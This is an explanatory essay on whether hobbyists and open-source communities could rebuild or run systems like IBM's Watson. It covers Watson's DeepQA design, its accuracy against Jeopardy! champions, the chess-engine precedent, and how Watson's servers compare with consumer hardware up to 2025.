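# Whether open-source communities can replicate large question-answering systems as consumer hardware improves

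## What the question asks and where it came from

In February 2011 Watson, a computer system from IBM, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. According to IBM's company history page *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the system ran on 90 servers without an internet connection and took about three seconds to answer a question. A team of more than two dozen scientists, engineers and programmers had worked on it for five years.

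Watson is a question-answering system, a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. Universities and software firms had built such systems for years, but they handled only simply worded questions, and *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns and allusions. Thompson (2010) reports in *What Is I.B.M.’s Watson?* that when IBM's most advanced earlier system was tested on 500 old clues in 2006, its confidence was usually too low for it to answer, and only 15 percent of the answers it gave were right.

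After the match, people asked how soon hobbyists could have a similar system at home, and whether they could build it themselves or would have to wait for IBM to sell it. People now ask the same questions about large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, which a few companies train at great expense.

### Two expectations

Before the match, John Kelly, the head of IBM's research laboratories, told Thompson that a Watson system could at first cost several million dollars because it needed at least one $1 million server. Kelly predicted that within ten years a much cheaper server, which any small firm could afford, would be enough, and that a laptop would be enough a few years after that. Counting from June 2010, this puts the small server at about 2020 and the laptop in the first half of the 2020s. Other IBM executives went further after the win. In The Hindu's *IBM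 predicts consumers will carry a Watson in the pocket within a decade*, Douglas Heintzman, a strategy director, expected phones and tablets to have the power of a Watson.

Within days of the *Jeopardy!* broadcast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) compared Watson with Deep Blue on his blog. Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM emphasized its specially designed chess chips. Before long, Aaronson recalled, programs such as Deep Fritz were playing about as well on desktop PCs. He asked how long it would take to get a computer *Jeopardy!* champion that "fits behind the podium", where a human contestant stands. In the comments he added that Watson would be even more impressive once anyone with a desktop PC could experiment with the technology.

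Kelly and Aaronson were hoping for slightly different things. Kelly had a product in mind, so a laptop Watson licensed from IBM would have fulfilled his forecast even if nobody outside IBM could make one. Aaronson wanted a technology that outsiders could take apart and experiment with.

### The chess precedent

Deep Blue consisted of 30 processors that controlled 480 custom chess chips. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, reported in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the machine searched a sustained 200 million chess positions a second. He expected the machine to shrink. Each original chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. A new design on a finer manufacturing process could reach about 30 million, and Hsu thought such a chip might let a desktop or even a laptop defeat the world champion.

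Small computers did reach world-champion level, but without the chip. In 2002 Deep Fritz, a commercial program that ran on computers anyone could buy, drew an eight-game match with Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor. In 2006 it beat Kramnik 4–2 on a machine with two Intel processors, evaluating 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

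So much of the improvement that Hsu had expected from better chips came from better software. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an essay on how much computing chess programs need, estimates that modern methods are worth about a hundredfold increase in computation, or ten years of hardware progress. It also estimates that the current version of Stockfish, a free chess program, would reach the level of the 1997 match on a PC from 1994. If that is right, home computers were powerful enough before the supercomputer won, but people lacked the software.

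Comparisons with Deep Blue involve some guesswork because IBM dismantled the machine straight after the match and, as Aaronson noted, it never played enough games to earn a rating. Ratings give a firmer date for when programs overtook people in general. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* places it in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win. That year, the program Rybka was rated 2902 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851.

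"Replicating" a system can mean several things, and chess has examples of them all.

*Rebuilding* means making a system again from its published design. In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. A month later a developer of the chess program Stockfish announced Leela Chess Zero, an attempt to recreate AlphaZero as free software. Volunteers lent their computers to play the practice games, and a central server collected the results to train the network. Leela reached grandmaster level within months, and in May 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer chess championship.

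*Matching* a system means reaching its measured performance with any design. Deep Fritz matched Deep Blue in this sense. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) published a description of Deep Blue, but its design depended on a special chip and a massively parallel machine, so it was of little use to a programmer writing for an ordinary PC.

*Running* a system means operating it on one's own machine after someone else has built or trained it. For example, anyone who downloads Leela's finished network and plays against it is running it without rebuilding any of it.

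Whether a home system counts as a match also depends on the measure. Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly when it must answer all of them. *Jeopardy!* contestants may stay silent, so the more useful measure there is precision at a given share answered, which is the share correct among the questions a contestant chose to answer. Thompson saw an IBM chart showing that past champions were first to the buzzer about half the time and got 85 to 95 percent of those clues right. A home system that gets 85 percent right on the half of the clues that are easiest for it may do much worse when it has to answer them all.

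### Four premises

Behind both expectations lies an inference that sounds almost too obvious to state. Computing gets cheaper, so whatever needed a supercomputer will later run at home, and a community can then make its own. The inference depends on four premises, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. The hardware arrives. Consumer hardware, meaning computers and graphics cards that a private person can buy and run at home, becomes powerful enough.
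2. The design is known, in enough detail for an outsider to work from it.
3. The data are available to people outside the company.
4. Someone does the work, and goes on doing it until the system is good.

In 2011, Watson used far more computing power than a consumer machine had. Society for Science's *Watson a game-changer for science* quotes David Ferrucci, who led the project at IBM, as likening Watson to 6,000 to 10,000 desktop computers working together. Not everyone at IBM trusted hardware improvements to close this gap. In the Hindu article in which his colleague promised Watson on a phone, Bernard Meyerson, the company's vice-president for innovation, said that chips were down to the atomic scale and that the trend toward smaller, faster and cheaper chips was nearly over.

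The hardware a task needs can also vary. When a reader objected that no computer in 2000 could have run Watson, Aaronson replied that part of the question is how much computing power and storage one really needs. Another reader suspected that most of Watson's computation went into strategies that led nowhere.

Watson's design was partly public. Thompson reported that many of its statistical techniques were already well known to computer scientists. The system stood out because it ran more than a hundred algorithms on a clue at once and then ranked the candidate answers. An outsider with a list of those techniques would still have to work out which to combine and how much to trust each one. Ferrucci's team learned this by adding algorithms, measuring the effect and tracing the errors after every practice game.

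Chess programmers had little trouble getting data, since a program like AlphaZero can generate its own games from the rules, but a question-answering system needs a source of facts. IBM's engineers loaded Watson with millions of documents, including dictionaries, encyclopedias, novels and plays. Some of these sources, such as Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, are free, but Ferrucci also spoke of licensing reference works, which a hobbyist may not be able to afford. One of Aaronson's readers thought Wikipedia was the main reason the feat was easier in 2011 than ten years earlier.

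Building such a system also takes a lot of labour. In 2007 IBM gave Ferrucci a team of 15 people and three to five years. Ferrucci told Thompson that early on a new algorithm could improve performance by 10 or 15 percent, but by 2010 half a percent counted as a good improvement. Volunteers who want to build a champion-level system also have to work through that period of small gains, without salaries.

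The number of premises that matter depends on the goal. Rebuilding a system requires all four. Matching its performance is possible without the original design, as with Deep Fritz, but someone must then find another design that works. Running a finished system requires only adequate hardware and an owner willing to release the system, and the user may only need to download it.

### Openness and compute

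A community project is led by volunteers, students, hobbyists or small non-profits, without a large company's budget. A well-funded lab is a company research group that can spend many millions of dollars on one system. Both can release free software, so a program that costs nothing is not necessarily a community project.

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may use, change and pass on, such as the chess engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. The code is most of what a newcomer needs for a conventional program, but not for a neural network, whose ability lies mainly in its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The more parameters a network has, the more memory it takes up.

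Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it at home and adapt it, but its maker may keep the training data and code secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, which an outsider with enough computing power could in principle use to rebuild it from scratch.

In this field, "compute" means the amount of computation a task takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Claims about what a home computer can do are often wrong because they confuse the computation used at different stages of a system's development and use.

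Answering compute is the computation needed to answer one question. For Watson, this was the work its 90 servers did in about three seconds. Kelly's forecast of a laptop was only about answering compute.

Training compute is the computation used in the training run that produces a model. The maker does this computation once, and people who download the parameters don't have to repeat it. Leela's volunteers had to do it themselves, so they pooled their machines to generate games, although one ordinary computer can run the resulting network.

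Development compute is the computation used for experiments while developers are still building a system. Thompson reported that Ferrucci cited it as a reason to take on *Jeopardy!*, because IBM's BlueGene supercomputers would let him run experiments dozens of times faster than anyone before him. The finished machine doesn't show how much computation went into developing it, so a hobbyist with hardware equal to Watson's can run a Watson but may still have far less compute than it took to work out how to build one.

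### Why forecasters care

The question matters to people who forecast the effects of AI because it bears on how long a new ability stays with the few organisations that first paid for it. During that time, those organisations decide who may use the ability and for what, and a government that wants to regulate it has only a few companies to deal with. Once the ability runs on home computers, neither the organisations nor the government has much control over it. The useful measure is the lag between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open one reaching it.

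Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied this process as diffusion, which he defines as the spread of trained models, code, datasets and algorithms from one actor to another. His series, as presented on Rethink Priorities' page *Ben Cottier*, opens by asking how transformative AI, or the means of producing it, might spread among companies, states, institutions and even individuals, and how to limit the risks. His case studies cover nine language models, with OpenAI's GPT-3 of May 2020 as the starting point. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he dates the first model better than GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, to seven months after it. An openly released model as good as GPT-3 took 23 months and came from Meta, a well-funded lab.

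Several of the premises had since become easier to meet. *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) found that training a model like GPT-3 had become much cheaper, thanks to better value in graphics processors, published information and open-source software. But the groups that had trained one by then were well-funded companies, or collaborations between companies, universities and government bodies. A forecast of when an ability will "spread" therefore has to specify which event it means, since a rival company matching the system, someone releasing a free download and volunteers training their own version can happen years apart.

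## How Watson answered a question

Outsiders who wanted to rebuild Watson had a published description to work from even before the match. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) described the design in a magazine for AI researchers, and the IBM team followed it with a set of technical papers in 2012. Despite its name, the design, DeepQA, does not use the deep neural networks behind today's chatbots. It is a pipeline in which each stage passes its results to the next. The early stages collect many possible answers, nearly all of them wrong, and the later stages look for evidence for and against each one.

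Ferrucci and colleagues give the example clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whom his successor, Gerald Ford, pardoned a month after Nixon resigned. Text about the pardon is easy to find, but it usually mentions both presidents, and Watson has to pick the right one.

### Finding possible answers

The IBM team read sample clues to work out what Watson's sources had to cover, then chose reference works and other texts to load into it. A program then enlarged the collection. Starting from selected documents, it retrieved related web pages, cut them into short passages that made sense on their own, scored each passage by how informative it was about the original document's subject, and kept the best. During a game, Watson searched only this stored collection.

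The first stage is *question analysis*. Watson parses the clue and looks for its focus, the part that can be replaced with the answer to make a plain statement. In the pardon clue, the focus is "He". Watson also looks for a word that gives the type of answer, which IBM calls the lexical answer type. In a clue about a chess move that involves two pieces of the same color, the word is "maneuver" (the answer is castling). The pardon clue has only "He", which narrows the answer to men.

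The IBM team examined 20,000 clues and found that they asked for 2,500 different types of thing. The 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues, and about 12 percent of clues had no explicit type. A programmer therefore could not cover most clues by building a database for each of a few types.

Watson works mainly from ordinary text. It can look up an answer in a database only when it recognises the relation the clue asks about, such as the one between an actor and a film. *Finding needles in the haystack* (Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, 2012) estimates how often this succeeds. The 20 most common relations appear in about 11 percent of clues. Watson detects about 60 percent of these, matches the name in the clue to the right database entry about 80 percent of the time, and has databases that cover about 80 percent of the relations it needs. Multiplied together, these figures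 suggest that database lookup should succeed for about 4 percent of all clues. In a test on unseen clues, it succeeded for 3.5 percent.

Some clues contain one question inside another. An example is a clue about the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. Watson has to run the pipeline once to find the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and again to find which is farthest north.

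The next stage, *primary search*, turns the important words of the clue into queries for several search engines, including the free programs Indri and Lucene. Watson searches encyclopedias in more than one way because the answer can be an article's title or be in its text. A clue about a country singer who went to prison for robbery and was later pardoned by Ronald Reagan matches the whole Wikipedia article on Merle Haggard, whose title is the answer. A clue about which country Aleksander Kwasniewski became president of in 1995 already contains the title of the most useful article, and the answer, Poland, is in that article's first sentence. Watson therefore runs a separate search through articles whose titles appear in the clue. It also looks for short passages in any document, such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974".

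Watson then extracts candidate answers from what it has found. It takes the titles of matching articles and the names and terms in passages, especially those with their own Wikipedia article, since about 95 percent of *Jeopardy!* answers are Wikipedia titles. The sentence about the pardon, for example, can supply both Ford and Nixon. A typical clue yields several hundred candidates.

Gathering evidence on every candidate answer would take too long, so Watson first runs a few quick tests, such as how likely a candidate is to be of the right type. IBM calls this *soft filtering*. Roughly 100 candidates pass, and the others go to the final ranking without further study. A type test cannot separate Ford from Nixon, because both are men.

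### Telling Nixon from Ford

Watson searches again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate's name to the query as a required word. For Nixon, one result is the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". It also contains Ford's name, so it can turn up as evidence for Ford.

More than 50 programs, which IBM calls scorers, then rate the evidence for each candidate. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving rare words more weight. The passage shares the pardon and the date with the clue whichever candidate Watson is testing, so Ford and Nixon get almost identical scores. Another scorer uses an algorithm originally used for comparing molecular sequences. It looks for the longest similar stretches of text, here "on Sept. 8, 1974", and the two men again score equally. More passages of the same kind would not help, because they too would tend to name both men.

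Another scorer distinguishes Ford from Nixon by comparing the *logical forms* of the clue and the passage, which show who did what to whom. A logical form is a graph in which the points are words and the lines are grammatical or semantic relations. In the passage, one line marks Ford as the person who pardons and another marks Nixon as the person pardoned. In the clue, "He" comes before the verb but is also the person pardoned. When the program lines up the two graphs, "He" matches Nixon, so Nixon gets a good score and Ford gets a lower one.

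*Structure Mapping for Jeopardy! Clues* describes a scorer of this kind. Its input is the logical form of the clue with the focus already marked, so it can go wrong if question analysis chose the wrong focus or if Watson misreads the grammar of either sentence. Word matching is cruder but still works when the grammar is hard to parse, which is a good reason to keep both.

Many scorers don't compare sentences. For the clue "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia", Watson's two most likely candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that checks dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Another scorer uses maps to support Beijing, but not Sydney, when the clue asks for an Asian city.

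Early researchers had hoped to translate each question into a formal language and derive the answer by logic. According to Chu-Carroll and colleagues, nobody had managed to do this reliably for unseen questions. Watson uses parts of this approach, but only as evidence to weigh with other evidence. *Explaining Watson Polymath Style* suggests that Watson almost completely abandons the standard view of semantics. This is encouraging for anyone rebuilding Watson, since no single component has to understand the clue.

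### From scores to a confidence

The scores often conflict. For the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", simple search scores are higher for Bolivia than for Argentina, the correct answer, because the news often reported a border dispute between Chile and Bolivia.

To see how Watson decides in such a case, IBM's researchers group the scores into an *evidence profile*, which shows how strong a candidate is on each kind of evidence. Bolivia scores well on popularity, but Argentina comes out ahead overall because it scores well on location, passage support and source reliability.

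That result depends on how much weight popularity gets relative to location. Each candidate had hundreds of scores, too many for anyone to weight sensibly by hand, so Watson learned the weights from old clues with known answers. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) describes the method.

Before the final ranking, Watson merges candidates that are different names for the same thing. Different documents may support "John F. Kennedy", "J.F.K." and "Kennedy", which would compete with one another if they stayed separate. But if Watson wrongly merges "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and answers with the airport, it misses a clue it would otherwise have got right. To reduce this risk, Watson ranks the candidates before merging them and normally keeps the name that ranked highest. In one practice game, Watson merged "sword"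 with "Excalibur" and answered "sword". When the host asked for something more specific, Watson gave "Excalibur".

The ranking itself uses *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method. Each candidate has a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, which include its evidence scores and some facts about the question. Watson multiplies each number by a learned weight b, adds up the results together with a constant b₀, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

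confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

A sum of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training finds the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Watson trained on about 25,000 old clues, which produced 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer, each with 550 numbers.

Watson uses logistic regression, a surprisingly simple method, to score candidate answers. Murdock and Tesauro report in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that the team also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but logistic regression consistently did best. Watson applies it repeatedly, in seven phases. An early phase cuts the list to 100 candidates and a later one cuts it to five, because a score that hardly matters among hundreds of candidates may decide between the last few.

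In the pardon clue, the alignment score is one of these numbers. If training has given it enough weight, it can rank Nixon above Ford even though their word-matching scores are nearly equal. Watson takes the candidate with the highest confidence and attempts to answer if that confidence is above a threshold set by its game-strategy program.

### How good the answers were

The threshold matters because a wrong answer in *Jeopardy!* loses as much as a right one earns. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of a good confidence estimate with two imaginary systems that are both 40 percent accurate.

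Suppose two systems can each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, but each answers only the 50 about which it is most confident. The first system is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so all 40 right answers are among the 50, and its precision is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The second system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so its 50 questions are in effect a random half. About 20 of those answers are right, and its precision stays at about 40 percent.

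A *precision curve* plots a system's precision against the share of questions it answers, starting with those it is most confident about. At the right-hand end, the system answers every question, so its precision equals its accuracy. The curve rises toward the left if the system's confidence estimates are useful and is flat if they are useless.

The human standard was to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and get 85 to 95 percent of those right. IBM's researchers derived it from nearly 2,000 past games, plotting each winner's game as a dot and calling the result the winners' cloud. Ken Jennings, during his run of 74 straight wins in 2004, answered 62 percent of the clues and got 92 percent of those right.

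By the end of 2008, about 70 percent of Watson's answers were correct when it attempted 70 percent of the clues. In 2010, about 85 percent were correct at the same share of attempts. For every 100 clues, right answers rose from about 49 to 60, and wrong answers fell by half, from about 21 to 10. Ferrucci (2010), in slides also titled *Building Watson*, plots eight versions from December 2007 to November 2010, the last of which was clearly competitive with human winners.

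The comparison with the winners' cloud favors Watson, though, because each human dot counts only the clues on which that player buzzed first, while Watson's curve counts every clue it would have attempted without competition. Jennings surely knew the answers to many clues on which an opponent buzzed first.

Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) offer a fairer comparison in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* To simulate realistic human opponents, they used past episodes to estimate the share of clues on which players try to buzz in, whether or not they succeed. Multiplying that share by precision gives the share of clues a player could answer correctly.

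| | Clues attempted | Precision | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestant | 61% | 87% | 53 |
| Champion (100 best players) | 80% | 89% | 71 |
| Grand champion (10 best players) | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78 |
| Watson in 2010 | about 70% | about 85% | about 60 |

On these figures, the Watson of 2010 was better than an average contestant and clearly worse than the best. It improved before the match, but probably not enough to catch up. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the full system was 71.1 percent accurate on 3,508 unseen clues. Even if Watson had answered every clue, it would have got about 71 in 100 right, while a grand champion gets 78 right without answering them all. The human figures are estimates from a statistical model, so a small difference would mean little, but this one is fairly large.

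Watson made up the difference with its speed on the buzzer, its betting and its choice of clues. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two grand champions all tried to buzz in, Watson would be first about 70 percent of the time. In simulations, Watson won 50 percent of its games with simple rules of thumb and 70 percent with its full strategy programs. In practice games, it won 64 percent of 73 games against ordinary contestants and, after many improvements, 71 percent of 55 games against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

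A home system can be useful without a fast buzzer or a betting strategy, so the fair comparison with Watson is on question answering alone. To match Watson, it would need to answer about 71 percent of all clues correctly or, if it answered only the 70 percent with its highest confidence scores, to get about 85 percent of those right. This is a lower bar than "better than Ken Jennings", which is how many viewers understood Watson's result.

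### What a rebuilder would have to reproduce

Watson relied on many algorithms, and Ferrucci and colleagues state that no one algorithm dominates. A hobbyist therefore won't find a few ideas in the IBM papers that made the difference. Brown and colleagues later measured this by removing parts of the finished system. When they removed all 50 evidence scorers, Watson's accuracy fell from 71.1 to 50.0 percent. Removing any one scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the loss was rarely large enough to distinguish from chance.

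Leaving out a few scorers, or writing worse versions of them, will make little difference. For example, all 16 components that check an answer's type added nearly 5 points together, and the best of them added 3 points by itself. A partial rebuild could therefore do respectably. However, getting from 50 percent to 71 percent took many small steps, and the whole system came to more than 500,000 lines of Java.

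Reaching 50 percent is not easy either, because that figure assumes Watson's own search. The scorers cannot pick a right answer that is not among the candidates. The team aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions. Chu-Carroll and colleagues later measured 87 percent on 3,344 unseen clues, excluding puzzles and other special types. Watson answered 71.3 percent of the same clues correctly, so it picked the right answer about four times out of five when that answer was among the candidates.

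Search failed for about three-quarters of the 429 clues for which the right answer never became a candidate, usually because the clue contained distracting detail. One clue asked for the animal whose neck provides *lardo*, a kind of cured fat, but opened with the name of the chef Mario Batali, and the search results were mostly about Batali. For the remaining clues, Watson found a suitable passage but failed to extract the answer, often because it was a common noun or a verb.

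The search engines were free, but installing them would not give a newcomer IBM's way of using them. When the researchers replaced Watson's mixture of searches with a single ordinary passage search, the method closest to what other question-answering systems did, accuracy dropped to 54.9 percent, even with all the scorers still in place. An outsider who reproduced every scorer but neglected search would lose most of the benefit.

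Brown and colleagues found that replacing Watson's final merging and ranking with a very simple version reduced performance by 4.4 points. The weights used to combine the scores can't be copied from IBM into another system, because they reflect the strengths and faults of IBM's scorers. A rebuilder has to run their own system on thousands of questions with known answers, record the scores of every candidate, and train new weights, then do it again whenever an important component changes. Old *Jeopardy!* clues are easy to find on J! Archive, a public website that records past episodes, but the rebuilder has to produce the scores on their own computers, and IBM ran thousands of experiments of this sort.

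IBM's own experience suggests that published descriptions are of limited help in reproducing results. At the start of the project, the team spent many months programming algorithms from the research literature and fitting them into an older system. Ferrucci and colleagues recall that it was difficult to get comparable results outside the original setting, and that the effort made no significant difference. Since these were professionals working from their own field's papers, outsiders working from IBM's papers should have expected similar trouble.

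### Moving the system to other questions

The difficulty of rebuilding Watson would matter less if the system were useful for more than a quiz show. IBM tested whether it was by using questions from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of evaluations for search and question-answering systems. TREC questions are worded much more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues, and the answers must come from a set of about a million documents.

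In mid-2008, with the help of Carnegie Mellon University, the team added components from two older question-answering systems to DeepQA. These components identify the types of answer that TREC questions require and find examples of them in text. The team also retrained the ranking on TREC questions to give each scorer a weight suited to the new task. Finding and fitting the components took just a few weeks. Accuracy on TREC questions rose from about 35 percent before these changes to more than 60 percent after them. Each of the older systems had scored below 50 percent on the questions it was designed for.

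The team repeated the experiment in 2010 with a better DeepQA, and this time the ranking could also use training on *Jeopardy!* clues. Accuracy was 51 percent before adaptation and 67 percent after it, nearly the same as on *Jeopardy!*.

Between 2008 and 2010 the researchers worked mainly on *Jeopardy!*, but the unadapted system still improved from 35 to 51 percent on TREC, so a good part of what they built was general. Chu-Carroll and Fan (2011) found the same for search alone in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*. Their methods retrieved a high share of the right answers for both *Jeopardy!* and TREC questions.

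The remaining 16 points came from new components and new weights. The team changed both together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether retraining alone would be enough for a rebuilder short of time. Both tests also use questions with short factual answers, so they don't show how DeepQA would handle a request for an explanation or an argument.

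## Watson's computing power and when home computers reached it

IBM ran Watson on 90 of its Power 750 servers. Each had 32 cores, the parts of a processor that each carry out a stream of instructions. *Watson* (2011), an IBM white paper from the month of the match, lists a total of 2,880 cores running at 3.55 GHz (3.55 billion clock cycles a second), 16 terabytes (TB) of memory and a speed of more than 80 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second.

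The servers were a standard product. *A Hardware & Software Overview* (Dow, 2011), a set of slides for an IBM talk, puts the retail price of a similar one at $34,500, or about $3 million for 90. IBM had a commercial reason for choosing them. *Humans Fight, But Watson's Chips Beat Quiz Champs* (Morgan, 2011) reports that Watson first ran on Blue Gene supercomputer hardware and that IBM switched to the Power 750 in 2010, knowing that the match would be a superb advertisement for it.

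### Watson's rank among supercomputers

People often described Watson's size by its rank among the world's supercomputers, but they disagreed about the rank. Tony Pearson, an IBM consultant, wrote on the company's community site in the week of the match that Watson would rank 94th. Dow guessed about 114th. Another claim, which still circulates, is that Watson had only half the speed needed to make the top 500.

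The TOP500 list ranks computers by Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations. For November 2010, TOP500 (2010) lists the 94th machine at 80.58 teraFLOP per second and the 95th at 78.68, so Pearson evidently looked up where 80 would rank. The last machine on the list reached 31.1, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2010), so the claim that Watson missed the list is wrong.

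Pearson's rank is too high, though, because the figure of 80 teraFLOP per second is almost certainly not a Linpack result. IBM's data sheet for a closely related server lists a maximum of eight operations per core per clock cycle. At that rate, Watson's 2,880 cores, each running at 3.55 billion cycles per second, would reach 81.8 teraFLOP per second if every core were busy in every cycle, which no real program achieves.

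At its main research center, IBM ran Linpack on a machine very similar to Watson, with 2,560 cores of the same type at a slightly higher clock speed. TOP500's *Power 750, Power7 3.86 GHz, 10GigE* lists its theoretical peak as 79.05 teraFLOP per second and its Linpack result as 58.31, or 74 percent of the peak. At the same ratio, Watson would have scored about 60. The similar machine ranked 192nd in June 2011. Watson was slightly faster, and the November 2010 list was less competitive, so Watson would have ranked somewhere between 100th and 190th on that list.

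The same TOP500 entry lists the near-twin's power consumption as 121 kilowatts. Scaled up to 90 servers, that is about 136 kilowatts, roughly what 100 American homes use on average. A hobbyist could not have powered the servers at home, even if they had been free.

### How long an answer takes on fewer cores

Pearson's post on the IBM site also explains why Watson was so big, by showing how long one question takes on different numbers of cores.

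| Hardware | Cores | Time for one question |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 1 | 2 hours |
| One server | 32 | under 4 minutes |
| Ten servers | 320 | under 30 seconds |
| Watson | 2,880 | under 3 seconds |

Two hours on one core is 7,200 seconds, so 2,880 cores splitting the work evenly would take 2.5 seconds, and a home computer with 12 cores would take 600 seconds, or ten minutes. Dividing the time this way is reasonable because most of the work splits into independent parts. For example, one core can gather evidence about Nixon while another gathers evidence about Ford.

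Ten minutes is probably too pessimistic, because the two hours refer to an early version of the program. Epstein, Schor and colleagues recall in *Making Watson fast* that the team largely ignored speed for two years, and that by the end of that time a question typically took one to two hours on one core. According to slides from IBM (2010), this was a 2.6 GHz core, slower than the ones Watson used in the match. Brown and colleagues report that the later program averaged 20 to 30 minutes per question on one core and took nearly two hours only on the slowest questions. At that average, 12 cores would need about two minutes per question, and a four-core desktop from 2011 would have needed five to eight minutes, if it had enough memory.

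The later figures also suggest that Watson used its cores rather inefficiently. Twenty to thirty minutes of single-core work would take about half a second if divided evenly among 2,880 cores, but Watson took about three seconds. Presumably many cores stood idle while the slowest parts of the analysis finished. A home computer with a dozen cores would waste less, since each core would nearly always have work to do.

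Watson needed to be fast only because of the rules of the game. Ferrucci and colleagues explain that it had to choose an answer and estimate its confidence in it while the host was reading the clue, which takes between one and six seconds. Watson's answers were already reasonably good at the end of 2008, but it still took two hours to answer each question on one processor. Dow pointed out that most organisations don't need a reply in three seconds and could make do with a smaller machine.

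IT Jungle's *Watson’s Prodigy Leads Power Systems Into The Cognitive Era* reports that in 2013 Manoj Saxena, who ran IBM's Watson business, told a company conference that Watson now fitted on a single Power 750 server. Saxena was promoting a reworked commercial product, so this doesn't prove that the quiz-playing program would have run well on one server. But the original Watson used the same model of server, so most of the reduction from 90 servers to one must have come from changes to the software and to the work it had to do.

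### When home hardware caught up

Watson had as many cores as about 700 four-core desktops and as much memory as 2,000 of the machines that Dow described as well equipped in 2011, with 8 gigabytes (GB) each. Both figures are well below the 6,000 to 10,000 desktops that Ferrucci mentioned. How far home computers have closed the gap also depends on the measure.

On paper, one gaming graphics card can match Watson's arithmetic speed, but only with less precise numbers. NVIDIA rates its GeForce RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, at about 83 teraFLOP per second for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, accurate to about 16 digits, and at these the RTX 4090 runs at one sixty-fourth of that speed, or 1.3 teraFLOP per second. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, reaches about 105 teraFLOP per second at 32 bits and 1.6 at 64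 bits, so it would take 50 of them to equal Watson's peak at 64 bits.

Games don't need 64-bit precision, so manufacturers leave most of the circuits for it out of consumer cards. NVIDIA's Titan V, which cost $2,999 in December 2017, was an exception and reached about 7 teraFLOP per second at 64 bits. The best cards a private person can buy have since become slower at 64-bit calculations.

Neither rating is a good guide to how well a card would run Watson, which mostly processed text rather than solving linear equations. According to Morgan, most of the analysis code was in Java, with C and C++ where speed mattered and the logic-programming language Prolog for analysing questions. Code like this follows links between words and takes different branches for different sentences. A graphics card is fast because it applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once, typically in groups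 of 32. When items in a group need different branches, the card runs the branches one after another, and the items not on the current branch wait. Watson's code would therefore leave most of a graphics card idle, even if someone rewrote it for one.

The arithmetic in the final ranking suits a graphics card, but there is too little of it to need one. Weighting 550 numbers for each of 100 candidates takes 55,000 multiplications, which any modern processor can do in a fraction of a millisecond.

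An ordinary desktop processor is a fairer comparison with Watson's servers. AMD's Ryzen 9 3950X, released in November 2019 at $749, has 16 cores that run at 3.5 GHz and can each do sixteen 64-bit floating-point operations per cycle. Together they can do 0.90 teraFLOPs per second, compared with 0.91 for one Watson server. The Ryzen 9 9950X, released in August 2024, can do about 2.2 teraFLOPs per second.

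Much of this improvement comes from wider arithmetic units, which help little with analysing text, so the gain for Watson would be smaller. We assume here that a recent desktop core does the work of three cores from Watson's time, though two or four would also be plausible. A 16-core computer is then worth 48 of the old cores and would answer an average question in 25 to 40 seconds. Matching all 2,880 of Watson's cores would take 60 such computers.

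**Memory.** A mainstream desktop in 2025 could hold at most 256 GB, about a sixty-fourth of Watson's 16 TB. Watson's servers averaged about 180 GB each, and desktops have been able to hold that much since 2023, when 48 GB memory modules came out.

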